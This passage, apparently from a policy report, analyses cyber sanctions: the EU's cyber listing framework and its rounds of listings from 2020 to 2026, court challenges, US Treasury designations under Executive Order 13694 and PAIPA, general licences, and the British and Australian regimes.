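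Dumortier and his co-authors also suggest that a listed person could seek the evidence more cheaply than through a lawsuit, by using EU data protection law to ask the Council for a copy of the personal data it holds on him. They argued that the Council could not refuse on security grounds without a specific legal act, and they knew of none in 2020. However, such a request probably wouldn't produce an intelligence agency's account of how it identified a hacker. Companies can't use this route because they have no personal data of their own.

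The framework and the listings have separate expiry dates. Ministers at first renewed the framework for a year at a time, but in 2022 and 2025 they extended it by three years, and it now runs to 18 May 2028. The Council of the EU last extended the listings on 11 May 2026, according to its *Timeline*, and they now run to 18 May 2027. The Regulation requires a review of the list at least every 12 months. Anyone on the list in May 2026 who wants the next review to consider a request for removal must submit it before 15 January 2027, according to the Council's *Notice for the attention of the natural and legal persons* (2026).

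In practice, a review may do little more than reword the reasons for a listing. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision amending Decision (CFSP) 2019/797* (2026) updated the reasons for listing four people and one company. One of them was Gao Qiang, a Chinese man listed over the Cloud Hopper campaign. The Council changed its statement that he "can be linked" to the hacker group behind the campaign to say that he "is linked" to it, but added almost no evidence.

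### Challenges in court

A listed party normally has two months to bring a case before the General Court, and the deadline is strict. Xavier Moreau, whom the EU had listed over Russian hybrid threats, lost his case because he filed it too late (Lester, 2026, *EU General Court finds Moreau’s delisting application is out of time*).

No court appears to have ruled yet on a listing under the cyber framework. This isn't very surprising, since a GRU officer with no property in Europe has little to gain from suing and might have to answer questions about his work. A hosting company with European customers has a much better reason to sue, so the listings of July 2026 may be more likely to reach court than the earlier ones.

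The nearest case concerns Positive Group, a Russian cybersecurity business that the EU listed under the Ukraine sanctions. The General Court upheld the listing, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *War in Ukraine* (2025). Under those sanctions, the Council only had to show that the business worked in the Russian IT sector and had an FSB licence, not that it had taken part in anything hostile. But under the cyber framework, the Council must connect every listed party to an attack or to someone involved in one.

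Another part of the ruling could apply more easily to cyber-attacks. The licence belonged to a subsidiary, but the court let the Council treat parent and subsidiary as one entity because the parent had decisive influence over the subsidiary. A company whose subsidiary took part in a cyber-attack might therefore not avoid sanctions by arguing that the two are legally separate.

Winning in court may not help much either. *EU Court annuls Mikhail Gutseriev’s February 2025 Belarus listing* (Lester, 2026) describes a Russian businessman listed under the Belarus sanctions. The court annulled the listing because the Council had no current evidence that he did business in Belarus. By then the Council had relisted him on the same basis, so he remained under sanctions. The need for current evidence could still matter in cyber cases, where the Council keeps renewing listings for attacks from years ago.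 A hacker who could show that he had quit in 2019 would have a reasonable argument for removal.

### Exceptions and limits

National authorities can release some of a listed party's frozen funds for food, rent, medicine, taxes and lawyers' fees, and sometimes for debts under contracts that predate the listing. They can also release money to pay a court judgment against the listed party. If the hospitals sued the gang in a Dutch court and won, they could ask for compensation from its frozen accounts, though the sanctions themselves don't award them anything.

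The making-available ban has gaps too. It covers money and "economic resources", which the Regulation defines as assets that someone could use to obtain funds, goods or services. The American order against North Korea also barred services, but the EU's cyber rules don't mention them separately. If a Belgian engineer gave the hosting company free advice, it would be unclear whether he had broken the ban. A software company that paid the gang another ransom after the listing would break it much more clearly, unless the company didn't know whom it was paying and had no reasonable cause to suspect.

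The framework doesn't provide for sectoral embargoes, which ban trade with a whole industry. The Council can freeze the assets of one hosting company, but it can't use these rules to stop exports of servers to the country where that company operates. It would need a different sanctions programme for that.

The framework has no secondary sanctions either. Foreign companies must follow the rules only for business they do at least partly in the EU, so a Dubai bank with no business in the EU can keep the gang's account open. The Council could try to list the bank itself, but it would have to show that the bank had supported the attack or was associated with the gang, and an ordinary account might not be enough. Otherwise, the EU can only encourage the bank's home government to adopt similar sanctions.

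## Whom the EU has listed, from 2020 to November 2026

By 16 November 2026 the Council of the EU had put 27 people and 12 organisations on its cyber sanctions list in seven rounds, two of them in 2020 and three in 2026. The Council added nobody for 44 months, between October 2020 and June 2024.

| Date | People added | Organisations added | Running total (people, organisations) | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
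| 30 July 2020 | 6 | 3 | 6, 3 | WannaCry, NotPetya, Cloud Hopper, attempted attack on the OPCW |
| 22 October 2020 | 2 | 1 | 8, 4 | Bundestag hack |
| 24 June 2024 | 6 | 0 | 14, 4 | Phishing of governments; Conti and Trickbot malware |
| 27 January 2025 | 3 | 0 | 17, 4 | Theft of data from Estonian ministries |
| 16 March 2026 | 2 | 3 | 19, 7 | Chinese hacking contractors; an Iranian hacking company |
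| 13 July 2026 | 8 | 4 | 27, 11 | Russian military intelligence, criminals, hosting companies and hacktivists |
| 16 November 2026 | 0 | 1 | 27, 12 | Attacks by NoName057(16) that made websites unavailable |

After the November 2026 round, the EU's cyber list has 27 people and 12 organisations. The Council of the EU numbers its entries, and in the July 2026 regulation the last person was number 27 and the last organisation number 11. The November round added one organisation and no people, according to the Council's *Russia’s FIMI and malicious cyber activities* (2026). A report in Bulgaria's 24 Chasa, *ЕС санкционира проруска хакерска група и близо 50 руски банки*, gives the same totals. The numbering would overstate the totals if the Council had removed anyone, but it matches those announced after earlier rounds.

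### The two rounds of 2020

The first round covered attacks from three countries. Four of the six people listed were the GRU officers whom the Dutch had caught outside the OPCW: Alexey Minin, Aleksei Morenets, Evgenii Serebriakov and Oleg Sotnikov. Only Morenets and Serebriakov were hackers; the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2020/1127* (2020) describes the other two as human intelligence support officers. The four had not damaged anything, so the Council based its case on the harm they would have done if they had got into the network, including to the OPCW's investigations.

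The Council listed the GRU's Unit 74455 for NotPetya and for attacks on Ukraine's power grid that cut off electricity in parts of the country in the winters of 2015 and 2016. The two remaining people, Gao Qiang and Zhang Shilong, had worked for Huaying Haitai, a company in Tianjin, China. The Council listed both men and the company over Cloud Hopper, which it described as a campaign against multinational companies on six continents. It linked Zhang to the hackers through malware he had developed and tested, and Gao through the servers the hackers used to control their malware.

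The only North Korean entry was Chosun Expo, listed for WannaCry and several other operations, including an attack on Poland's financial regulator and an attempted theft from a Vietnamese bank. The Council did not list Park Jin Hyok, the programmer OFAC had sanctioned along with the company two years earlier.

On 22 October 2020 the Council of the EU adopted its second round of listings, over the 2015 hack of the Bundestag. It listed Igor Kostyukov, the head of the GRU; Dmitry Badin, a GRU officer; and the GRU's 85th Main Centre for Special Services, also known as Unit 26165. The Council then kept renewing the existing listings but made no new ones until 2024.

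### Ransomware and Estonia

When listings resumed in June 2024, the Council of the EU sanctioned criminals as well as spies. It listed Mikhail Tsarev and Maksim Galochkin as key figures behind Conti and Trickbot, malware that came from a criminal group called Wizard Spider and had hit hospitals and banks. The Council said these were its first sanctions on ransomware criminals.

The other four people belonged to two groups that trick officials into giving up passwords or opening infected files. Ruslan Peretyatko and Andrey Korinets belonged to Callisto, which stole information about defence and foreign policy. The Council described Callisto as a group of military intelligence officers, although Britain and the United States had linked it to the FSB, a different service. Oleksandr Sklianko and Mykola Chernykh belonged to Armageddon, an FSB-backed group that attacked governments in Ukraine and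 the EU.

In January 2025 the Council listed Nikolay Korchagin, Vitaly Shevchenko and Yuriy Denisov, officers of the GRU's Unit 29155, for hacking Estonian ministries in 2020. The stolen data included business secrets and health records, according to the news site EUbusiness. Unit 29155 was better known for assassinations and bombings than for hacking. The EU had sanctioned the unit in December 2024 under a separate framework for Russia's "destabilising activities".

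### Contractors in China and Iran

The Council listed two Chinese companies and one Iranian company on 16 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted restrictive measures against entities* (2026). The first was Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing cybersecurity company whose products the hacker group Flax Typhoon had used to compromise more than 65,000 internet-connected devices.

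The second, Anxun Information Technology (also known as i-Soon), sold hacking services. The Council of the EU accused it of attacking governments and critical infrastructure and of selling classified information. The Council also listed the company's founders, Wu Haibo and Chen Cheng.

In its reasons, the Council held Anxun responsible for cyber-attacks, but Integrity only for giving them technical and material support. It wrote that hackers had "routinely used" Integrity's commercial products and infrastructure, but did not state what the company knew about its customers' plans. The evidence of knowledge may have been secret, or the Council may have thought the pattern of use was enough. If it thought the pattern was enough, that should worry any technology company whose products are useful to hackers, though Integrity would have a good argument in court if the Council couldn't show closer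 involvement.

The Iranian company, Emennet Pasargad, had carried out several smaller operations under different names. It compromised a Swedish text-message service, offered the subscriber database of the French satirical magazine *Charlie Hebdo* for sale, and took over advertising billboards during the Paris Olympics to show disinformation. The Council also cited the company's attempt to interfere in the 2020 American presidential election. A hacked billboard is hardly a significant attack on its own, so the case for listing the company depended on the incidents taken together.

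The next day, China's foreign ministry told the EU to "correct its erroneous approach", according to Insurance Journal's *EU Sanctions Chinese and Iranian Companies for Cyberattacks* (2026).

### The joint package of July 2026

Four months later the EU adopted its largest package of cyber sanctions, listing eight people and four organisations, all tied to Russia. The only intelligence officers among them were Roman Puntus and Evgeniy Bashev of Unit 29155. According to the Council of the EU, Puntus organised attacks and recruited hackers, while Bashev owned Impuls and controlled a server used for hacking. The Council cited WhisperGate, a campaign against critical infrastructure in Ukraine, and attacks on transport in the member states.

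Three of the others were in the malware business. Vitaly Kovalev, known online as "Stern", was a senior figure in Trickbot and Conti, the operation whose members the EU first listed in 2024. Maksim Voronin and Maksim Gordienko developed and distributed LummaC2, a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Criminals could pay to use it, and the Council said it was among the world's most used tools of its kind in 2024 and 2025.

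Alexander Volosovik owned the hosting company Media Land, which the Council listed together with its sister company, ML.Cloud. Their customers included the ransomware operations LockBit and BlackBasta.

The last two people, Yuliya Pankratova and Denis Degtyarenko, were hacktivists, hackers who claim a political cause. Both worked for the Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, which the Council linked to Unit 74455. Pankratova had also founded Z-Pentest. The Council had listed Unit 74455 in 2020 and said it was still attacking the EU.

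The cyber regulation lists eight people, although press reports and the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, gave the number as nine. As The Brussels Times explained, the Council listed the ninth, GRU deputy commander Ivan Kasyanenko, under a separate framework on Russia's destabilising activities. The Council accused him of organising payments for attacks on American and allied troops in Afghanistan and linked him to the 2018 poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Britain, neither of which was a cyber-attack.

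Britain sanctioned 24 people and organisations on the same day, but its list only partly matched the EU's. Both lists included Impuls and people behind LummaC2. Willkie's *UK and EU impose joint sanctions targeting Russian cyber networks* (2026), a law firm's summary, also mentions people associated with Rybar, a Russian media company, and two more GRU leaders, Vyacheslav Stafeyev and Ivan Senin. Each side made its own legal decision, so the sanctions were "joint" mainly in their timing and accusation. The shared timing has some practical value, because a target named on one list has less chance to move money before the other side freezes it.

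The EU and the UK both accused the FSB's 16th Centre of a failed attack on Polish energy plants. British officials calculated that 500,000 people could have lost electricity, according to Daily Sabah's *EU, UK target Russia with 1st joint cyber sanctions package*. The EU and several member states also summoned Russian diplomats.

### NoName057(16)

The November round added only NoName057(16), a pro-Russian hacker group that appeared in March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine. It specialises in denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops responding. 24 Chasa reported that the group's targets included energy, finance, transport and water companies, and political parties and candidates during elections.

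Attacks that knock websites offline usually do less damage than ransomware. Libnanews' *Russian interference* (2026) points out that such an attack doesn't show that anyone stole data or took control of a system. The Council could still count the attacks as interference with information systems, but their significance must come mostly from how many there were and whom they hit.

Banks would probably also struggle to apply sanctions to such a group. In July the Council identified Z-Pentest by a suspended X account and a Telegram account, with no company number or street address. A bank can't match either account to a customer. The ban on making funds available does at least prohibit European sympathisers from sending the group money.

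The EU announced that day that it had listed 30 people and two organisations. All 30 people and one of the organisations, a Moscow propaganda business called the Social Design Agency, went on the list for destabilising activities.

### From officers to suppliers

In 2020, six of the eight people on the cyber list were GRU officers, compared with two of the eight people in the July 2026 package. Among organisations, two of the first four listed were units of the Russian armed forces, but all eight added since then are companies or hacker groups.

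The Council's first round of listings included the contractors Huaying Haitai and Chosun Expo, for reasons that resemble those it gave for Impuls six years later. Listing businesses that serve many attackers, such as Media Land and the sellers of LummaC2, is new. It probably makes sanctions more useful, since a hosting company needs suppliers and paying customers.

Going by the ties the Council described, 23 of the 27 people and seven of the 12 organisations on the list are linked to Russia, though many of them are criminals and hacktivists with no official post. The other four people and three of the organisations are linked to China, and the remaining two organisations are companies, one linked to Iran and one to North Korea. One entry is surprisingly few for North Korea, given how much its hackers have stolen, but the EU has other sanctions against the country, so the cyber list alone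 understates the EU's response.

The list therefore reflects which cases governments could document and were willing to pursue, and is a poor guide to who attacks Europe most. For example, Czechia accused China over APT31 in May 2025, but the Council did not mention that accusation in its reasons for listing either of the two Chinese companies it added ten months later.

### Why listings stopped and resumed

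Ministers discuss listings in private, so outsiders have to infer the reasons for the gap from the dates and names. The unanimity rule makes listings harder, but it also applied in 2020 and 2026, so it can't explain the gap by itself. During the gap, ministers agreed unanimously to keep the framework and the existing listings, so no government was determined to end cyber sanctions. But a rule that lets any government hold up a case may still be a serious obstacle when nobody is pushing very hard for the listing.

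Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine can't have caused the gap either, since it came 16 months after the Bundestag listings, but it may have prolonged the gap. The invasion gave sanctions officials far more work, and the Ukraine sanctions gave them another way to list Russians. The Social Design Agency's first EU listing, in 2023, was under the Ukraine sanctions, according to *UE sancționează grupul de hackeri pro-ruși NoName057(16)* (Vlădescu, 2026). The EU also condemned Russia's attack on the KA-SAT satellite network, carried out in support of the invasion, but it appears to have made no listing under the cyber framework because of that attack.

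Later, the war probably helped listings resume, because by 2024 the EU had little left of its normal relations with Moscow to protect. The Council of the EU called Russia's conduct in cyberspace an integral part of the invasion, and 17 of the 19 people it has listed since then have ties to Russia. But the first of these listings came more than two years after the invasion, so hostility towards Russia was not enough on its own to restart them.

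Relations with China explain only why the EU listed no Chinese party for more than five and a half years and has never put a Chinese state agency on the cyber list, although it has listed two Russian military units. Trade gives European governments a good reason for caution. But a wish to avoid offending Beijing would not have stopped them from listing Russians between 2020 and 2024, and China's objections didn't prevent the March 2026 round.

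The supply of fully prepared cases may matter more than any of these factors. The attacks behind the 2020 rounds took place between 2014 and 2018, and investigators and allied governments had already published much of the evidence. The Council then needed new cases, which took years to prepare, as the Estonian and Flax Typhoon cases did. That preparation time may explain part of the gap.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the Council also left older cases alone, such as the theft of emails from Macron's campaign. Most plausibly, the easy cases ran out, and governments were reluctant to pursue hard ones until the war changed their view of Russia. That fits the dates, but the Council's private records might show otherwise. The faster pace is very recent. Five of the seven rounds came after the gap, but three of those five were in 2026, and one of the three added a single name.

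### The framework on Russia's destabilising activities

The Council created this separate framework on 8 October 2024. It covers people involved in Russian government actions or policies that undermine the security, stability or independence of the EU and its members, according to EEAS's *Russian hybrid threats*. Those actions can include sabotage, election interference and disinformation as well as hacking. The first listings, on 16 December 2024, covered 16 people and three organisations, according to The Record's *EU issues first-ever sanctions over ‘Russian hybrid threats’*. By November 2026 the list had grown to 111 people and 21 organisations, making it longer than the older cyber list.

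Some cyber cases now go on the list for destabilising activities too. In December 2025 ministers used it to list members of Unit 29155 and its hacker group, Cadet Blizzard, over cyber-attacks. Ukrainska Pravda's *EU expands sanctions against Russia due to hybrid and cyber threats* (2025) describes the package that included these listings. The unit itself and some of its hackers are now on that list, while the three officers from the Estonian case are on the cyber list, as are Puntus and Bashev, who were added later. The Council could probably have justified either list for most of them.

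The newer framework gives the Council two advantages. The Council doesn't need to show that a cyber-attack with a significant effect took place, so it can list a propagandist, or a general like Kasyanenko whose alleged offences involved money and poison. Libnanews explains that since 20 May 2025 the Council has also been able to target ships, aircraft and communications infrastructure used in destabilising activities, and transactions with banks and cryptocurrency services. Vlădescu gives servers and network equipment as examples of what it can target. If Russian hackers rented a server through a chain of front companies, the Council could ban dealings involving the server without first proving who owned or controlled it, which an asset freeze would require.

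To use the newer framework, the Council has to connect the target to the Russian government. The cyber framework has no such requirement, so it is the better place for the two LummaC2 developers. The reasons for their listings describe customers who were out for money and don't mention the Russian state. The newer framework also wouldn't apply to Flax Typhoon. If its operators moved to rented servers, the Council could list the hackers and their suppliers, but it couldn't ban dealings involving the servers themselves, which it could do in a Russian case.

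## How the US Treasury designates, and how Britain and Australia differ

An EU listing needs the agreement of 27 governments, whereas the US Secretary of the Treasury can make a designation after consulting only the Attorney General and the Secretary of State. OFAC prepares the case and publishes the name on its Specially Designated Nationals List, and the freeze takes effect at once. The power rests on a national emergency that the president must renew every year. President Trump issued the latest renewal notice on 24 March 2026, according to the notes accompanying the original order in the Federal Register (2015).

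### What Executive Order 13694 covers

Under the order's main criterion, the attack must have been launched or directed, at least in substantial part, from outside the United States. A hacker in Ohio meets this condition if he takes orders from Moscow, but not if he acts alone. The attack must also have contributed to a threat to American national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability, or be reasonably likely to cause one. It must also fit one of six descriptions, which include disrupting a computer, stealing data for profit, interfering with an election and carrying out a ransomware attack.

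These criteria used to be stricter. The table compares Obama's Order 13757 of December 2016 (Federal Register, 2017) with Biden's Order 14144 of January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025).

| Part of the test | December 2016 | Since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to the United States | "a significant threat" | "a threat" |
| Link between the activity and the harm | "purpose or effect" | "purpose of or involve" |
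| Disruption of a computer | Must be "significant" | Any disruption, or compromising stored information |
| Ransomware | No separate ground | Separate ground, including attacks on allies |
| Breaking in without further harm | No separate ground | Separate ground, but only for "a significant threat" |
| Leaders and directors of a designated organisation | No separate ground | The Treasury can designate them for their position |

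Neither version requires the Treasury to prove that anyone intended the harm. "Purpose or effect" covered a hacker who meant to steal data and crashed a hospital's network by mistake. "Involve" also covers him and may cover more, because an operation can involve disrupting a computer even if the disruption was only a step towards something else. The main criterion uses the word "malicious" only to describe ransomware, though the word is also in the order's title, so a designated person could argue that an accident doesn't count.

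The Treasury can also designate anyone who gave an attack material, financial or technological support. If a hosting company in Dubai rents servers to a ransomware gang, for example, OFAC could designate the company for supporting the gang's attacks. Once the gang itself is on the list, OFAC could also designate the company for selling it any goods or services, even ones unrelated to hacking. The support clause doesn't require the company to know what its customer is doing, whereas the clause on people who profit from stolen trade secrets applies only if they know the secrets were stolen. This suggests that the drafters deliberately left knowledge out of the support clause, although it would be hard to justify in public designating a supplier who plainly knew nothing.

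### The limit to foreign persons

On 6 June 2025 Trump narrowed the order. Section 3 of the White House's *Executive Order 14306* (2025) replaces "any person" with "any foreign person" in both of the paragraphs that let the Treasury choose new targets, so the limit applies to suppliers as well as attackers. The Treasury can no longer use the order to sanction an American hacker who takes orders from Moscow, an American hosting company that serves a foreign gang, or an American AI developer, though prosecutors can still charge them.

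The order doesn't define "foreign person". American sanctions rules normally treat citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under American law and anyone physically in the country as "US persons". If everyone else is foreign, the Treasury could designate the Irish subsidiary of a Californian company, but not the parent. Being American probably wouldn't protect a subsidiary of a designated foreign company, because OFAC's ownership rule would freeze the subsidiary's assets without a separate designation.

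The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) says the order was meant to prevent "misuse against domestic political opponents". It also claims the order clarified that sanctions "do not apply to election-related activities", and Defense One's *Trump limits use of cyber rules to punish US hackers, election meddlers* (2025) reported the election point as one of the changes. But Trump left the election criterion exactly as Biden had worded it, so the Treasury could still designate a foreign hacker who altered voter records. Officials who read the Fact Sheet may well hesitate to propose such a designation.

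### Russia, trade secrets and country programmes

The cyber order is one of several powers that OFAC can use against hackers. In 2017 Congress passed the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act (CAATSA), which covers people who knowingly undermine cybersecurity on behalf of the Russian government. Friedman argues that CAATSA turned cyber sanctions from an option for the president into a legal duty. The Act's wording supports this, but the duty is weaker in practice because the president still decides whether a person's conduct qualifies.

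The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act (PAIPA) covers the theft of trade secrets, with or without hacking. The State Department decides whether a foreign party knowingly took part in, or benefited from, a significant theft. It must also find that the theft caused, or was likely to cause, a significant threat to the United States. This is harder to show than what the current cyber order requires, since for most attacks that order requires neither knowledge nor a "significant" threat.

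The government first used PAIPA on 24 February 2026, against a Russian company called Matrix, which trades as Operation Zero. The company buys and sells exploits, which are techniques for breaking into computers through flaws in their software. The law firm Baker McKenzie says Operation Zero had bought at least eight that were made exclusively for the American government and its allies. The seller, a former employee of an American defence contractor, later pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets. OFAC accused Operation Zero of reselling the exploits to at least one unauthorised user.

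OFAC designated four people and three companies under the cyber order that day, including the owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, and two related businesses with addresses in Dubai, according to OFAC's *Cyber-related Designations; CAATSA* (2026). The State Department added PAIPA sanctions on Zelenyuk, Operation Zero and one of the Dubai companies. PAIPA lets the department choose from a list of penalties, and it chose five for the two companies: a full asset freeze, a cap on American bank loans, and bans on foreign exchange, bank payments and investment. Since the freeze already prohibits nearly all dealings, the other four probably add little.

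On 19 October 2026, in the second use of PAIPA, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to Linwei Ding, whom a San Francisco jury had convicted in January of stealing Google's AI trade secrets, according to Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026). A judge later threw out Ding's separate convictions for economic espionage and sentenced him to just under a year in prison. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) includes several Beijing investment partnerships, so the law can reach financiers as well as the company accused of using the secrets.

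A week later China's commerce ministry proposed rules of its own on stolen trade secrets. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) explains that under the draft, the ministry could ban an accused foreign company from trading with China or investing there. Officials could also act on an "actual threat" before any harm occurs.

OFAC also relies heavily on sanctions programmes against particular countries. The cyber order requires it to tie a target to an attack or to someone already under sanctions, while under a country programme it may only need to show that the target works for a government body already on the list. CNAS's *Sanctions by the Numbers* (2021) gives this as a likely reason OFAC used the cyber order for only 19 percent of its cyber-related designations of Iranian targets, and for none of the 18 North Korean ones.

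### Why an American designation bites harder

Much of the difference comes from the dollar, since American banks handle so many payments between foreign companies. A foreign bank that lost access to dollars could lose much of its international business, so it has good reason to drop a designated customer even where local law doesn't require it. The euro gives the EU some of the same power, but fewer companies outside Europe use it to pay each other.

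OFAC can also fine a company that broke the rules without knowing it, a standard known as strict liability. The maximum civil fine is a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger. A prison sentence requires proof of wilful conduct. The EU's cyber rules, by contrast, protect anyone who didn't know they were breaching them and had no reasonable cause to suspect it. One drawback of the American approach, according to Peters, is that banks often refuse whole categories of risky customers, including honest ones, who may then turn to cryptocurrency or to smaller banks with weaker controls.

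A third reason is the 50 percent rule. OFAC treats a company as frozen if designated parties together own at least half of it, even if the company itself is not on any list. If one designated hacker owns 30 percent of a software company and another owns 25 percent, American banks must freeze its account.

Extreme Networks, an American maker of networking equipment, agreed in October 2026 to pay about $2 million to OFAC and the Justice Department in a case involving this rule and the Russia sanctions, according to Steptoe. In March 2018 its Russian subsidiary bought a set of customer contracts, one of which named a missile manufacturer as the end user. OFAC had not designated the manufacturer, but a designated state company owned most of it. Extreme's compliance team missed this and then approved nine orders that falsely named another Russian customer, although several showed the manufacturer's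 email or office address.

This rule explains less of the gap between American and EU sanctions than it seems to. The EU also freezes property that a listed party controls but does not own, while OFAC's rule counts only ownership. A hacker who owned 20 percent of a company but gave all the orders might therefore expose it to an EU freeze but not an American one. The American rule is so effective because OFAC is known to enforce it with large fines.

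Some American laws go further and let the government impose "secondary sanctions" on foreigners who have no connection with the United States. A bank in Kazakhstan might break no American law by paying a Russian company in roubles, but if that company is under certain Russia sanctions, the United States could cut the bank off from dollars or freeze its assets. OFAC put the warning "secondary sanctions risk" beside all seven names in the Operation Zero case.

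The Iran programme goes further still. In August 2026 the Treasury extended it to the digital assets, technology, gold, aviation and shipping sectors. According to Arnold & Porter's *A Tale of Two Sanctions Programs* (2026), a foreign company in these sectors now faces risk because of its sector, even if it has never dealt with a designated party.

The cyber order has no secondary sanctions of this kind, but its support clause can have a similar effect. If a Dubai bank kept a listed gang's account open, OFAC could designate the bank for providing a service to the gang. The EU would struggle to list the bank for that alone.

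### Whom the United States has designated

OFAC first used the cyber order in December 2016, 20 months after Obama created it. Obama had just added the election criterion, and the government sanctioned nine Russian people and organisations, including the FSB and the GRU, for interfering in that year's presidential election. OFAC also designated two criminals, Alexsey Belan and Evgeniy Bogachev. CNAS puts the delay down to the difficulty of attributing attacks, but that can't explain all of it, because the FBI had blamed North Korea for the Sony attack within a month. Officials may also have wanted to keep the new power in reserve, or to avoid a quarrel with Beijing.

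On 15 March 2018, OFAC sanctioned 19 people and five organisations, including the GRU for the second time. It used both the cyber order and CAATSA, and cited NotPetya as well as election interference. The GRU was already under an asset freeze, so the second designation mainly added a public accusation and the risk of secondary sanctions for its foreign partners.

OFAC sanctioned Park Jin Hyok and Chosun Expo in 2018, then the Lazarus hacker group and two of its offshoots in September 2019. It used the existing North Korea programme both times. Obama had created the cyber order in response to the attack on Sony, but the sanctions on those accused of that attack didn't depend on the order.

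CNAS counted 311 cyber-related designations under all programmes up to April 2021, including 141 of Russian targets, 112 of Iranian targets and 18 of North Korean targets. Nearly all the remaining 40 targets were people and companies elsewhere who had worked with someone from those countries, although six were Nigerians accused of email and romance scams. The pace rose from about ten designations a year under Obama to 90 in 2020. Peters used a different list, ending in December 2020, and found that only 26 of more than 300 targets appeared to have no ties to a state, and that about half of all the targets had also faced criminal charges.

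Both counts are old. OFAC has since sanctioned many more ransomware criminals, so the share of targets without state ties is probably higher now. By April 2021, OFAC had designated nobody for hacking on behalf of the Chinese government, even though prosecutors had charged more than 25 Chinese nationals with cyber offences. CNAS linked this partly to an understanding between Washington and Beijing that treated commercial espionage differently from ordinary spying. OFAC began designating Chinese hacking contractors in 2024 and sanctioned Integrity Technology Group in January 2025, 14 months before the EU did.

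Defense One's *Treasury sanctions Iranian hackers tied to critical-infrastructure breaches* (2026) reports that on 24 August 2026, during a war with Iran, the Treasury sanctioned nearly 60 people, companies and ships, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the action an "economic D-Day". Only five of the targets were sanctioned for hacking. The Treasury accused four of them of working in a group directed by Iran's intelligence ministry, and said that three of the four had broken into American energy companies, hospitals and banks since late 2023. It accused the fifth, Arman Kahzadian, of taking over a cryptocurrency wallet that held just over $30,000.

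Prosecutors had charged four of the five a week earlier. The Treasury also alleged that two members of the group had stolen data from an Iranian telecommunications company for their own profit. If true, the accusation may harm the two men in Tehran more than the freeze does.

Trump signed another cybercrime order, number 14390, in March 2026, but it created no new power to designate anyone. Skadden's *White House Announces Cybercrime Executive Order* (2026) explains that the order told officials to plan how commercial security companies could help with "attribution, tracking, and disruption" of attackers. The order also asked the Attorney General to recommend a programme to compensate victims of online fraud. The companies' help with attribution could matter for sanctions, because they often hold the evidence that ties a named person to an attack.

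### General licences

Sanctions on an organisation that does ordinary work as well as hostile work can harm people who have no part in the hostile work. To limit this harm, OFAC publishes general licences, which permit a class of transactions that the sanctions would otherwise forbid. Anyone who meets the terms can rely on a general licence without applying for it. A company whose transaction isn't covered by a general licence has to ask OFAC for a specific one.

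The FSB was an early example because, besides running spies and hackers, it approves imports of products that contain encryption, including most phones and computers. When the United States sanctioned the FSB in December 2016, American companies could no longer apply for the permits they needed to sell such products in Russia. OFAC issued a general licence in February 2017 that let them apply and pay modest fees for the permits, but they still could not sell anything to the FSB itself. A later version, General License 1C of April 2023, is still on OFAC's list of cyber licences.

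OFAC acted faster for Anco Water Supply. It issued the company's licence on 23 April 2026 (OFAC, *Publication of Cyber-Related Sanctions Regulations Web General License 2*, 2026), the same day it sanctioned a network of Cambodian scam centres (RegAlert, *Counter Terrorism, Counter Narcotics, and Cyber-related Designations; Issuance of Cyber-related General License*, 2026). The licence covers transactions that are a normal part of treating or distributing drinking water, including those of companies in which Anco owns at least half. A supplier can therefore sell Anco chlorine and take payment for it, but can't use the licence to deal with anyone else on the list.

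Both licences show that OFAC can freeze an organisation's property while letting one of its functions continue. National authorities in the EU can release frozen money for particular needs, but mostly case by case. A bank may still refuse a payment that a general licence allows, because checking the terms costs money and a mistake could bring a fine.

### Britain

Peters described the British and EU regimes as closely mirroring the American one, but the three define the offence differently. Britain's Cyber (Sanctions) (EU Exit) Regulations 2020 cover breaking into an information system and interfering with a system or its data, as well as attempts to do these things. The activity must also fall under one of four headings:

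- It undermines the integrity, prosperity or security of Britain or another country, or someone intends it to.
- It causes economic loss or harms the commercial interests of those affected, or someone intends it to.
- It undermines an international organisation, or a body that governs sport or the internet, or someone intends it to.
- It affects a significant number of people indiscriminately.

Either harm or intent is therefore enough under the first three headings, and the fourth doesn't mention intent. An intruder can be designated for wrecking a company's records by accident, or for trying to wreck them and failing. The EU's text is less clear about intent, and mentions wilful attacks only in its preamble.

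The British threshold is also lower as written. The regulations set no minimum for economic loss, so an attack that cost a dentist £500 would fit the second heading. But a minister who imposed sanctions over such an attack would have trouble persuading a judge that they were proportionate.

Unlike the United States, Britain does not limit its sanctions to foreign persons. It has sanctioned a British citizen, the video blogger Graham Phillips, under its Russia rules, and the High Court upheld that decision in 2024. It could in principle put a British hacker or technology company on its cyber list too, though prosecutors and regulators would normally act first. Since June 2022 British officials have been able to fine companies that broke financial sanctions unknowingly, as OFAC can. Britain's ownership rule covers companies that a sanctioned person controls, as well as those in which that person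 holds more than half the shares. But Britain does not threaten secondary sanctions, and far fewer foreign payments pass through London in pounds than through New York in dollars.

### Australia

Australia's parliament added cyber-attacks to the country's sanctions law in December 2021. The law's "thematic" sanctions, which also cover conduct such as corruption and human rights abuses, target a kind of conduct wherever it occurs, as the American cyber order does. The foreign minister can impose an asset freeze and a travel ban on anyone who caused a significant cyber incident, helped to cause it or was complicit in it. An attempt also counts if the incident would have been significant had it succeeded.

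The word "significant" makes the Australian threshold closer to the EU's than to Britain's. Malice appears to be a factor the minister may weigh in judging significance, rather than a separate condition. If so, a very damaging accident could still qualify, but the lack of malice would count in favour of whoever caused it. "Complicit" normally implies some knowledge of what is going on, so a supplier who did not know what his customer was doing would have a better defence in Australia than under the American support clause.

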